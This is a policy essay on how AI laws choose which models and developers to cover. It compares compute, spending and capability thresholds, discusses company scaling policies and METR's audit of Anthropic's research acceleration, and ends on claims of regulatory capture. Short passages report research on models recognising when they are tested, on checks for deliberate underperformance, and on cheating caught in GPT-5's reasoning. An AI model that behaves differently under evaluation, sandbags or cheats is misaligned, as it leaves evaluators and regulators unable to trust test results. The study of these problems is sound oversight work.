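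If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, frontier runs will go from 10^26 operations today to 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. A fixed threshold could not keep covering every model above a given level of ability and also cover only the most advanced models, because the first aim would require cutting the threshold ninefold over those two years and the second would require raising it sixteenfold.

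A compute threshold that lawmakers leave unchanged is likely to cover more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above 10^25 FLOP will grow from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028, and the number above 10^26 from two to 81. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No model on the market exceeded 10^26 when Biden signed his order. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

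These forecasts somewhat overstate the future burden because one company may release several models a year. Revenue tests would also exempt many smaller developers from the most expensive duties. Still, a regulator with a small technical staff could have to read reports about dozens of models that are years behind the best.

One solution is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that such a rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But applying it would require knowing the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A moving threshold would also release older models from the rules while they were still dangerous. A model that can help a novice build a biological weapon does not become harmless when a better model appears, unless society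 has improved its defences in the meantime.

The EU and California have different ways of updating their rules. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without new legislation and should consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Ansari cites a proposal to raise that threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The National Law Review explains that California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions every year and may recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

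The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, with a review at least every two years, but the U.S. House text gives no power to lower them. Yet the official is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by a fixed amount of harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). If better methods made a weapon-building capability possible at 10^25 FLOP, the official could not lower the compute threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law. A ban on lowering the threshold does protect small companies from the steady spread of regulation that worried Tyler Cowen, but in this case it would undermine the bill's main purpose.

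### What training compute leaves out

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between compute and risk is weak and keeps changing, because better data and training methods let small models outperform much larger ones. For example, she pointed out that Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion.

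The small Llama model had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much training compute. The rule for training compute gives some 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon, which was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, and some 7 × 10^23 FLOP for the Llama model, which was trained on about 15 trillion. That is still a large gap for two models released seven months apart. The example shows that compute ranks models badly, but it doesn't show that the laws miss the most capable models, because both were far below any legal threshold.

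Hooker's point about risk is harder to answer, because two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in the information they can provide about viruses, how reliably they refuse dangerous requests and who can use them. Developers also spend some compute on making models safer, so a higher total can mean less risk. Sastry and colleagues, who favour regulating compute, accept that specialised models may be dangerous with very little compute. Biden's order dealt with part of this problem by setting a much lower threshold for biological models, but the state laws did not copy it.

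Later developments have strengthened her case. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it works for longer. This extra computing happens after training, each time someone uses the model, and none of the thresholds includes it.

OpenAI also released a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. A Microsoft paper estimated that it had about 100 billion parameters, though that figure may be wrong. At that size, o1-mini would have needed about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than eight times as many as the larger model in the earlier example. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini.

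*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that with enough computing at run time, a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24, though these figures are illustrative rather than measured. Run-time computing costs money with each use, which limits a lone criminal more than a large company, and it improves big models as well as small ones. But it means that a model's training total no longer determines what the model can do.

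Developers can also build on existing models by distilling a large model into a small one, compressing it, or adapting a model whose files are public. SB 53 counts the compute from the original training run when a developer modifies its own model. But it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A start-up that spends a little money adapting another company's huge model therefore appears to fall outside the law. This would exempt thousands of harmless businesses, but also anyone who removes the safeguards from another company's model.

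The original text of New York's RAISE Act, on the State Senate's website, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little compute the distillation took. Maldonado notes that the March 2026 amendments removed this provision. It would have covered some small models that posed no danger, but it was the only American trigger aimed directly at abilities gained through distillation.

A developer can also run many small models together, each handling part of a task. A law that measures each model's computing power separately would treat the group as no more dangerous than its largest model.

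### The case for a rough filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler, who proposed compute only as a first filter, call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because regulators can use both. They suggest combining training compute with test results or the number of users. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the total for improvements in algorithms. In the earlier example, a model trained two years from now with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would count as if it had used 10^26. But regulators and companies would have to agree on the rate of improvement, which is much harder to establish than the number of operations.

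How accurately a compute threshold must identify dangerous models depends on what the law does with the models it covers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that if a law only requires registration, a company covered by mistake just has to do some unnecessary paperwork. A ban on releasing a model needs much more careful targeting. By this reasoning, a threshold of 10^26 operations is good enough for the reports that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer.

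Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than covering a harmless one, and it would matter more under the FRONTIER Act than it does in California. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order only against a frontier model, not against a smaller model that posed the same imminent danger. The bill would also stop states from filling part of the gap. This is an argument for letting emergency powers cover any sufficiently dangerous model, even if routine duties start at 10^26.

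*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly compares three possible compute thresholds. In early 2025 it put the frontier at about 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would catch models with new abilities that are hard to predict, 10^25 would catch models that might already be dangerous, and 10^24 would be the most cautious but could burden developers for little benefit.

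The experts whom Governor Newsom appointed after his veto gave the fullest advice on combining criteria. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) group the possible criteria into four kinds: features of the company, the cost of building the model, what the model can do, and its effect on the public. They recommend choosing criteria according to the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to protect start-ups, for example, they can exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. If they want to prevent misuse, test results are a better criterion.

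Bommasani and colleagues then ask of each measure when officials can know it, how easy it is to determine, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first question and reasonably well on the other two. Test results match the danger more closely but arrive late, and experts still disagree about which tests to trust. The number of users is unknown until after release, and a developer that publishes its model's files may never learn it. They conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a simple first filter. They also want officials to be able to replace the measure when it stops working, not just change the threshold.

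The same experts warned against using ordinary measures of company size. DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a highly influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees compared with big corporations. A size test could also cover a huge bank that was only experimenting with AI.

SB 53 follows this advice only in part. The California State Assembly's analysis presents the bill as carrying out the report's recommendations, but the bill reserves its main duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. A company must first meet the compute test, so the bill would not cover the bank. But a company like DeepSeek would face only the lighter duties if its revenue were low, however capable its model was.

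### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and say lawmakers could use spending on compute instead. They take no position on how strict the duties should be, which could range from publishing safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

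Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Nothing a drug maker does after a pill leaves the factory makes that pill more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day, and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. US law therefore regulates many financial companies according to their size and other features.

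Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. If it uses a powerful model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, the risks depend on the staff and other software involved. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon. Rules for the whole company can cover all of these dangers.

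A company-level law also doesn't need to define a "new" model. Developers alter their models all the time, and a duty to report each new one could lead to disputes over which changes count. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies across all its systems, and would report big decisions in between. A small model such as o1-mini would fall under the same duties as larger OpenAI models because the same company made them.

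Companies might try to avoid the trigger by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by combining the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat closely connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Verification may be harder than they suggest, because a cloud provider can confirm how many chips a customer rented but not how a private company divided its payroll between advanced AI and everything else.

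The more serious weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost falls threefold each year. In three years, a company could develop it for about $37 million, far below the threshold. A spending threshold can therefore go out of date much as a compute threshold can. Ball and Ramakrishnan believe it would need less frequent changes, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. That is a good reason to use it to identify the leading companies, but it does not help identify companies that later develop the same capabilities for less money.

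Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem. If only a few smaller firms had dangerous models, a second set of company rules might cover them. If such models spread widely, governments might consider strict limits on owning and using them, but those limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including with the most advanced AI. They also argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, since those companies would be the first to encounter new dangers.

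Lawmakers have begun to combine the two approaches. The FRONTIER Act starts with compute and then uses money to decide which developers need a safety framework and an auditor. Its threshold of $1 billion over three years averages about $333 million a year, a third of Ball and Ramakrishnan's figure, so it would cover smaller developers. Some of its duties apply to the company's practices, such as security and internal use. But the required framework covers only the company's frontier models, so the smaller models that Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about could still fall outside it.

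Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further towards regulating companies as a whole. They want auditors to examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making, as well as its models. They define frontier AI by performance rather than by compute or spending, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan contributed to the paper, as did several researchers who had helped to make the case for compute thresholds. Contributors did not have to endorse every claim, but their involvement suggests that people who disagree about what should trigger regulation can agree on much of what it should require.

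California's legislators knew that SB 53 would leave small firms uncovered. They wrote in its findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In the EU, a scientific panel can already alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP, but only if someone has tested the model and noticed the risk.

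## Can a law be triggered by what a model is able to do?

Lawmakers use computing power and spending as proxies for their main concern, what a model can do or help people do. A capability threshold is meant to measure this directly. US lawmakers have so far left companies to write their own capability thresholds. The leading developers have done so since 2023, so there is some evidence about how well such thresholds work.

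### How a capability threshold works

A developer begins with a harm, such as a biological attack that causes catastrophic damage, and then describes the ability that would make it more likely. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a biological weapon.

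Next, the developer chooses tests that would reveal the ability. It might quiz the model on virology, or compare how well novices plan an attack with and without the model's help. The tests also need a margin, because detecting the ability only when a model is already dangerous is too late. Anthropic's first policy set the margin at a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not predict it with confidence using its methods.

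Finally, the developer decides which safeguards the ability requires. To reduce the risk of its models being used to make biological weapons, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place.

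### From a research proposal to company policy

People with ties to effective altruism did much of the early work. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training and release. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center were among the co-authors. Open Philanthropy had funded both organisations. That September, the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which later became the nonprofit METR, set out a "responsible scaling policy". A developer would say in advance which model abilities it could handle with its current protections, and would stop if a model exceeded those abilities.

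Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At the Seoul summit that month, companies promised to publish frameworks, to define the point at which a risk became intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that point.

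The three companies worry about similar dangers but define them differently.

| Danger | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; a higher threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon | Meaningful help for novices making a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021; a higher threshold for helping experts to make a new one | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
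| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | The equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer for every researcher; a higher threshold for a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or full automation of any Google team that improves AI |

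A company that had doubled the speed of its research would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but would still be far below OpenAI's upper one. Google DeepMind's "substantially" could be read in many ways. Its wording on weapons and cyberattacks also differs in kind, because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do.

### Promises the companies have weakened

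Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it "cannot commit" to taking the industry-wide measures on its own.

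Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. It admits that this has not happened yet. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises.

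Under the new version, Anthropic still says it will maintain its existing protections against biological weapons regardless of what competitors do. It has also made some further commitments that apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. In an April 2026 revision, Anthropic clarified that it may still choose to pause. But people can no longer rely on the policy to stop a dangerous training run. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for cases where competitors are reckless.

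Anthropic had made some smaller changes earlier. In October 2024 it extended the time between rounds of testing from three months to six to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round three days late. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its new security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

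Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and now covers it under its ordinary usage rules. Google DeepMind describes some of its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry and may not adopt them if others don't.

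All three companies make a version of the competition argument for regulation. That argument explains why a company might refuse to stop alone, but it is much less persuasive as a reason to weaken cheap measures, such as filters, that hardly slow a company down.

### Anthropic crosses its own line

Anthropic provided a practical test of such policies on November 10th 2026, when it announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

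There are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, which the company does not think is close. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further.

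Anthropic measures progress on a logarithmic scale. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient at using it, the gain is ninefold. Double speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain in a year would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace (log 18 ÷ log 9), even though 18 is twice 9.

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

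The main evidence was an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, was probably about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Nobody knows how far the result extends to messier work.

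METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Anthropic's policy compares progress with what would have happened without much AI help. If the causes add together, other factors alone would have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.18, so the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). METR's central figures would then fall short of an observed doubling, which may help to explain why Anthropic relied on its own expectations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

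Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say only that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic said the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That danger is real, but the arrangement let the company alone decide how much evidence the public would see. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

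An earlier disagreement shows why this access mattered. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that a true figure above two was "plausible". METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15th were low, but considered it possible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

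Anthropic made the final decision itself. Its expectations may well have been right, and waiting for benchmark results would have meant acting after the research had sped up. In the October 26th filing, the company warned that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But it has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

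Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research, more thorough tests of Claude's behaviour, and public risk reports that an outside expert reviews. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include a strong argument that even the best-resourced attackers could not steal a model, as well as controls that would bind a company's own chief executive.

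### Why the tests are hard to trust

Sometimes a test misses an ability because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. By August 2026, its best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models scored so highly that the results no longer separated a strong model from a dangerous one.

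Companies then have to rely more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its then-current research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One piece of evidence was a staff survey about how useful the models were. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty in judging such effects. METR had measured this difficulty in 2025 by randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools on 246 tasks. The 16 experienced software developers who did the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20 per cent faster.

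It is also unclear how much a model with a high score would help a real attacker. In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. But the trial did not test whether people could carry out their plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps for making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with just the internet.

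The models in the laboratory trial may still have been useful. Participants with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that they were 1.4 times as likely as the others to succeed on a typical one. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced their chance of success or more than doubled it. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Trials like this take months, so their results will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

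A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. In early 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test.

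Testers can look for signs that a model is hiding something, which suspicion alone does not prove. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a list of questions meant to show that the results were not misleading. These checks depend on the model writing down its real reasons and the company answering honestly.

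Even good tests cannot settle what a vague threshold means. In February 2026 Anthropic defined its research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, which differ because research also depends on computing power. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April, and in May it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

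In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously risky model that technically stays below it. That flexibility may be sensible, but a law that imposes fines or stops a release has to be clearer so that companies can tell in advance what it requires.

### Who should set the threshold?

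The simplest legal approach is to make each company publish its own thresholds and follow them, as California does. Developers know their models best, and they can change a threshold much faster than a legislature. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one lowers its standards. California makes large developers publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

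A company that sets its own thresholds can choose an easy one or rewrite one it is about to cross. A law that punishes broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic deals with California's rules in separate compliance documents, so a model can reach a threshold in its voluntary policy without creating any legal duty. Lawmakers could require every framework to cover certain dangers, or delay any change that weakens a threshold until a regulator has seen it.

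A regulator could instead set one threshold for everyone. This would largely remove the competitive problem that Anthropic and OpenAI cite for their retreats, at least among companies the regulator can reach. Anthropic thinks the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) calls statutory thresholds authoritative but "slow and coarse". A regulator would also need enough experts to keep its tests up to date, and a bad official test could do more damage than one company's bad test because every developer would rely on it.

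A regulator would also have to decide how much danger the public should accept. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that a limit on risk is more principled than a limit on capability. A highly capable model with excellent safeguards may be safer than a weaker one that anybody can download and alter. They think regulators should ultimately set risk limits, because the public bears the risk.

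For example, suppose that 50 people a year try to carry out a biological attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 50 × 0.000001 × 100,000 = 5 deaths a year. If the regulator will accept up to 10 more deaths a year, a model can be allowed to triple each attacker's chance of success at most. If there are 500 attackers, the limit is an increase of a fifth, and if there are five, it is 21 times the original chance. Nobody knows the number of attackers well enough to choose between these limits.

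For this reason, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend using an acceptable level of risk to help choose capability thresholds and, for now, relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions. This would at least make companies and regulators state their assumptions. It would be much riskier to let a company release a model just because its own estimate of the danger was below a legal limit.

Independent auditors could check whether a model has crossed a threshold, whoever sets it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest is about the best that outside testers offered in early 2026, and it relies heavily on what the company tells them. The second would give auditors more private information and a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious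 deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

METR's work at Anthropic is a good argument for such audits, since outsiders would otherwise have known only that the company's estimate was below two. It also shows that a law would need to give auditors access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill, and let regulators read the parts of the report that the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

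Few people have the skills to audit AI developers, and many of them might like to work for the companies they audit. One member of METR's team had turned down a job at Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they may look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, limits on shopping around for auditors, and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. They also warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. Bommasani and colleagues would give outside evaluators legal protection so that a company could not threaten them for testing its models in good faith.

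Auditors will often be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as METR was for Anthropic's July models. A law therefore needs a rule for uncertain cases. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's biological threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards. OpenAI did the same with its ChatGPT agent two months later. A statute could require this approach for filters, security and monitoring, which are worth having even if the model turns out to be below the threshold. Withdrawing a model is much more disruptive, so a regulator should need stronger evidence before ordering it.

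## Is the advocacy a case of regulatory capture?

Whoever rules on such uncertain cases will rely heavily on information from the companies, which have a lot of money at stake. Many critics, drawing on an old idea in economics, think the problem starts earlier and that the industry benefits from the rules the movement has asked for.

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can subsidise companies, fix their prices or keep out new competitors, which companies can't easily do themselves. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Such rules last because a few companies share the gains while the losses are spread across many people. If a rule moves $1 a year from each of 100 million customers to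 five companies, each company gains $20 million a year and has good reason to hire lobbyists, while each customer has little reason to fight the rule.

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how rules that serve private interests win public support. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to act, and the two groups did not need to conspire. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this "bootleggers and Baptists" pattern to AI in a June 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies that would profit if the government protected them from start-ups.

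*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. To prove capture, an investigator would therefore have to show not only who profits from a rule but also who lobbied for it and how, and that it leaves the public worse off. Harm to the public is the hardest of these to establish, because people disagree about what regulation is for. A bad law that a charity won without any help from industry would not count as capture under this definition.

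Critics make three separate accusations: that the rules protect the leading AI companies from competition, that industry has prevented or weakened the rules, and that the movement is too close to the companies to restrain them.

### Do the rules keep competitors out?

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state rules that was damaging start-ups. California's governor had just signed SB 53, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported it.

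Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company would have preferred a single federal standard and backed the state law only because Congress was slow. In his view, simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups would help the whole industry. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that they could help avoid the kind of restrictive reaction the nuclear industry suffered.

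A rule can protect big companies if it imposes a fixed cost that small ones cannot spread over many sales. Suppose compliance takes 20 full-time staff at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with $100 million in sales, 2 per cent at $500 million and 0.02 per cent at $50 billion. SB 53 exempts the smallest of these companies from its main duties, which apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. A company just over that threshold would still pay about a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the $50 billion company.

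Audits need not add much to a developer's costs. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, which at $10,000 per person per week comes to about $275,000. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a developer at that threshold, ten such studies a year would cost less than 1 per cent of average annual AI spending, not counting its own staff's time. Strong security or a delayed release could cost far more.

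Few companies would have to pay these costs. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law, the Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Chen Yuli (陈, 2026), in the Chinese-language article *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, counts five companies that qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Chen nevertheless argues that established companies can adapt most cheaply, while newcomers must pay a very high price to enter. But a newcomer would pay nothing until it was earning or spending on that scale, and by then compliance would cost it much less than its chips.

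Licensing fits Stigler's theory much better. An official who grants licences can keep a company out of the market, while a requirement to publish a safety plan still lets it enter. Established companies would also probably help to write the tests that newcomers had to pass. In 2023 OpenAI openly called for licences for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI then had the best model on the market, and groups close to effective altruism wanted licences for their own reasons, so Yandle's pattern fits that year well.

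OpenAI was much less enthusiastic once it had an actual bill to consider.

| Proposal | Could officials stop a competitor's model? | Positions of large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Licences (2023) | Yes | OpenAI in favour |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously in favour after amendments; Elon Musk in favour |
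| California SB 53 (2025) | No | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Yes, for limited periods, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic circulated its own, mostly weaker draft |

Most of the leading AI companies fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if strict rules reliably kept competitors out. Anthropic came round to the bill, but only after asking for lighter duties, which a company that wanted a high barrier would be unlikely to ask for. Sacks could reply that Anthropic favours rules it already follows, so only its rivals have to change. But SB 53 gave Anthropic little advantage, because most of its big competitors had already promised to publish safety frameworks.

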